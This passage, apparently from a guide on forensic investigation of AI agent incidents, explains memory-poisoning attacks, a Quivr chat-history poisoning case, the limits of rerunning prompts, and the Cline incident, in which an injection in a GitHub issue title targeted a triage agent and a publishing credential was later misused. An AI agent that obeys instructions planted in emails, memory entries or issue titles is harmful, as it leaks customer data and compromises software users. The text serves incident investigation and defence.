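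When an attack goes through the agent's memory, the run that stores the malicious text and the run that does the harm may be weeks apart, and neither looks like a complete attack on its own.

Suppose a customer complains that a copy of her invoice went to an unknown address. The email that started the run is a genuine request for the invoice and contains nothing suspicious. The log shows that before sending the copy, the agent read memory entry 311, which lists that address for copies of her invoices. The log also identifies the run that wrote the entry eleven weeks earlier, after someone impersonating the customer sent an email about her "preferences". An investigator who looks only at the later run might decide that the model invented the address.

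The investigator must now reconstruct two runs and cover eleven weeks instead of one day. They must also trace forward from the memory entry to every run that retrieved it or a later copy. That may be only a handful of runs, all from the same customer's messages, if each customer has a separate memory, but it could be thousands if all customers share one.

The investigator also needs the entry's text as it was when the agent read it. If the agent has since rewritten the entry, the current version may look harmless or contain an instruction that wasn't there at the time.

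Cai and colleagues worked through a similar case with Quivr, an open-source assistant. An attacker sent a chat message containing false information, which the application saved in its chat history and the assistant later repeated to another user. The analyst first traced the bad answer back to a read from the chat history table. A separate search traced a route from an incoming chat message to a write to the same table, which connected the two traces.

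That connection is weaker than the one in the retailer's log. It shows that a chat message could enter the table and later reach a user, but not which message did. The analyst assumed that the attacker had used the chat window, because changing the database directly would require its credentials and knowledge of how it stored the text. That assumption is reasonable, but someone with a stolen database password could have produced the same bad answer. To rule that out, an investigator would need the database's record of who wrote the entry.

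### Why rerunning the prompt may not reproduce the event

An investigator can test an explanation by giving the agent the same email again and seeing what it does. This creates a new event, which can differ from the original. Recomputing a diagnosis with AgentTriage, by contrast, uses the saved log and never calls the model.

Chance is the simplest. Models usually choose among likely next words at random, so the same input can lead to different actions. The retailer's agent obeyed the hidden passage in two of seven runs. If that were its true rate, five reruns would all turn out harmless about 19% of the time:

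$$\left(\frac{5}{7}\right)^5 \approx 0.19$$

Seven runs are too few to establish how often the agent follows the injected instructions. The rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 71%. If an agent followed them only 2% of the time, 100 reruns would still have a 13% chance of producing no leak.

The system may also have changed since the incident. The provider may have updated the model, the customer may have placed new orders, and the agent's memory may contain different entries. Using saved tool results avoids some of these differences, but only while the model makes the same calls as before. If it searches by order number instead of customer number, the investigator will have no saved result to return. A web page is even harder to recreate, because the attacker can change or delete it, or show it only to agents.

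A successful rerun proves that the attack can work, but not that it worked on the day in question. The investigator can learn more by rerunning the retailer's email repeatedly, for example 20 times with the hidden passage and 20 times without it. If the agent tried to mail the orders in six of the runs with the passage and none of the runs without it, this would be good evidence that the passage causes the behaviour. The tests should use a copy of the system whose mail and refund tools do nothing, since a rerun with the real tools could leak the data again.

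### The Cline incident

These problems arose in a security incident at Cline, which makes an open-source AI programming tool. On 17 February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program on npm, a public registry of software packages. Three accounts provide the main evidence. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes the release and the response. *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), by the researcher who had reported the underlying weakness, gives a history of the disclosure and of suspicious build records. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reconstructs the attack from public GitHub data.

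Cline had set up an AI agent to sort the issues (bug reports) filed on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue, and the agent could run commands, so an instruction in an issue's title could get the agent to run an attacker's code. That code could plant files in a storage area that Cline's nightly release job also used, and the release job had access to the publishing credentials.

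| Date | Event | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the agent | Cline's code history |
| 1 January 2026 | adnanthekhan reports the weakness privately and gets no reply | Both Cline and adnanthekhan |
| 28 January (UTC) | An unknown account files issue 8904 with an injection in its title, then closes it about five minutes later with the title "user error" | A public archive of GitHub activity |
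| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way | Public build records |
| 9 February | adnanthekhan publishes the weakness; Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes and starts replacing credentials | Both Cline and adnanthekhan |
| 11 February | Cline says it has revoked every exposed credential | A message that adnanthekhan quotes |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Someone publishes version 2.3.0 with a credential that still works | Cline's post-mortem |
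| 17 February, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version, then revokes the credential | Cline's post-mortem |

There is strong evidence of what the attacker published. Cline compared the package with the previous release and found that the main program was byte-for-byte identical. The only changes were a new version number and a command that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. Cline also checked every release since 21 December against its source code or its records of authorised releases, and found no other unauthorised version.

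There is also good evidence that someone tried an injection on the live system. The attacker renamed issue 8904, which is no longer on GitHub, but Bargury recovered the original title from the public archive. The title contained an instruction for the agent to install a package from code the attacker controlled. The issue came 20 days before the unauthorised release, so an investigation limited to the day of the release would have missed it.

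The published records don't directly connect that issue to the stolen credential. Cline's post-mortem explains how an attacker could have taken the credential, but not when or in which run someone did. The failed release jobs fit the attack. A cleanup step in them ended without output, which adnanthekhan recognised as a sign of a known tool for planting files in that storage area. adnanthekhan considered the issue-sorting agent the most obvious route for the attacker, but said it was unclear whether the attacker had used it. Bargury is more confident and attributes the whole sequence to the account that filed the issue. The timing and technique support this but don't prove it.

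Some of the evidence has also disappeared, because the package fetched a script from a page that someone later deleted. Bargury writes that the script could not be recovered, but a list at the end of the same article marks it as recovered. Without the script, rerunning the issue title would not reproduce the attack. In a copy of Cline's project, adnanthekhan got the agent to run test code on every attempt. This shows that the weakness was real but doesn't establish that issue 8904 succeeded.

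Three kinds of record could narrow the gap. The agent's inputs and commands for issue 8904 would show whether it obeyed the issue's title. Network records from the release job could show when the credential left, and npm's records of the credential's use might show who had it. None of the three accounts includes these records.

Cline's statement that nobody accessed user data also goes further than the evidence it gives. The file comparison shows that the package contained no malicious code, which makes such access unlikely. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* more carefully states that Cline reported finding no evidence of exposure.

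Cline's most damaging mistake came from relying on an incomplete list of tokens. While replacing its credentials on 9 February, Cline deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. It then checked a management page that listed no active tokens, but that page didn't display the exposed one. On 10 February, an anonymous sender told adnanthekhan that stolen credentials still worked, and adnanthekhan told Cline. Cline replied that it had revoked them all and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases. The audit result was correct at the time, but it couldn't show whether anyone still had a working token. Cline now tests the old credential to confirm that it no longer works.
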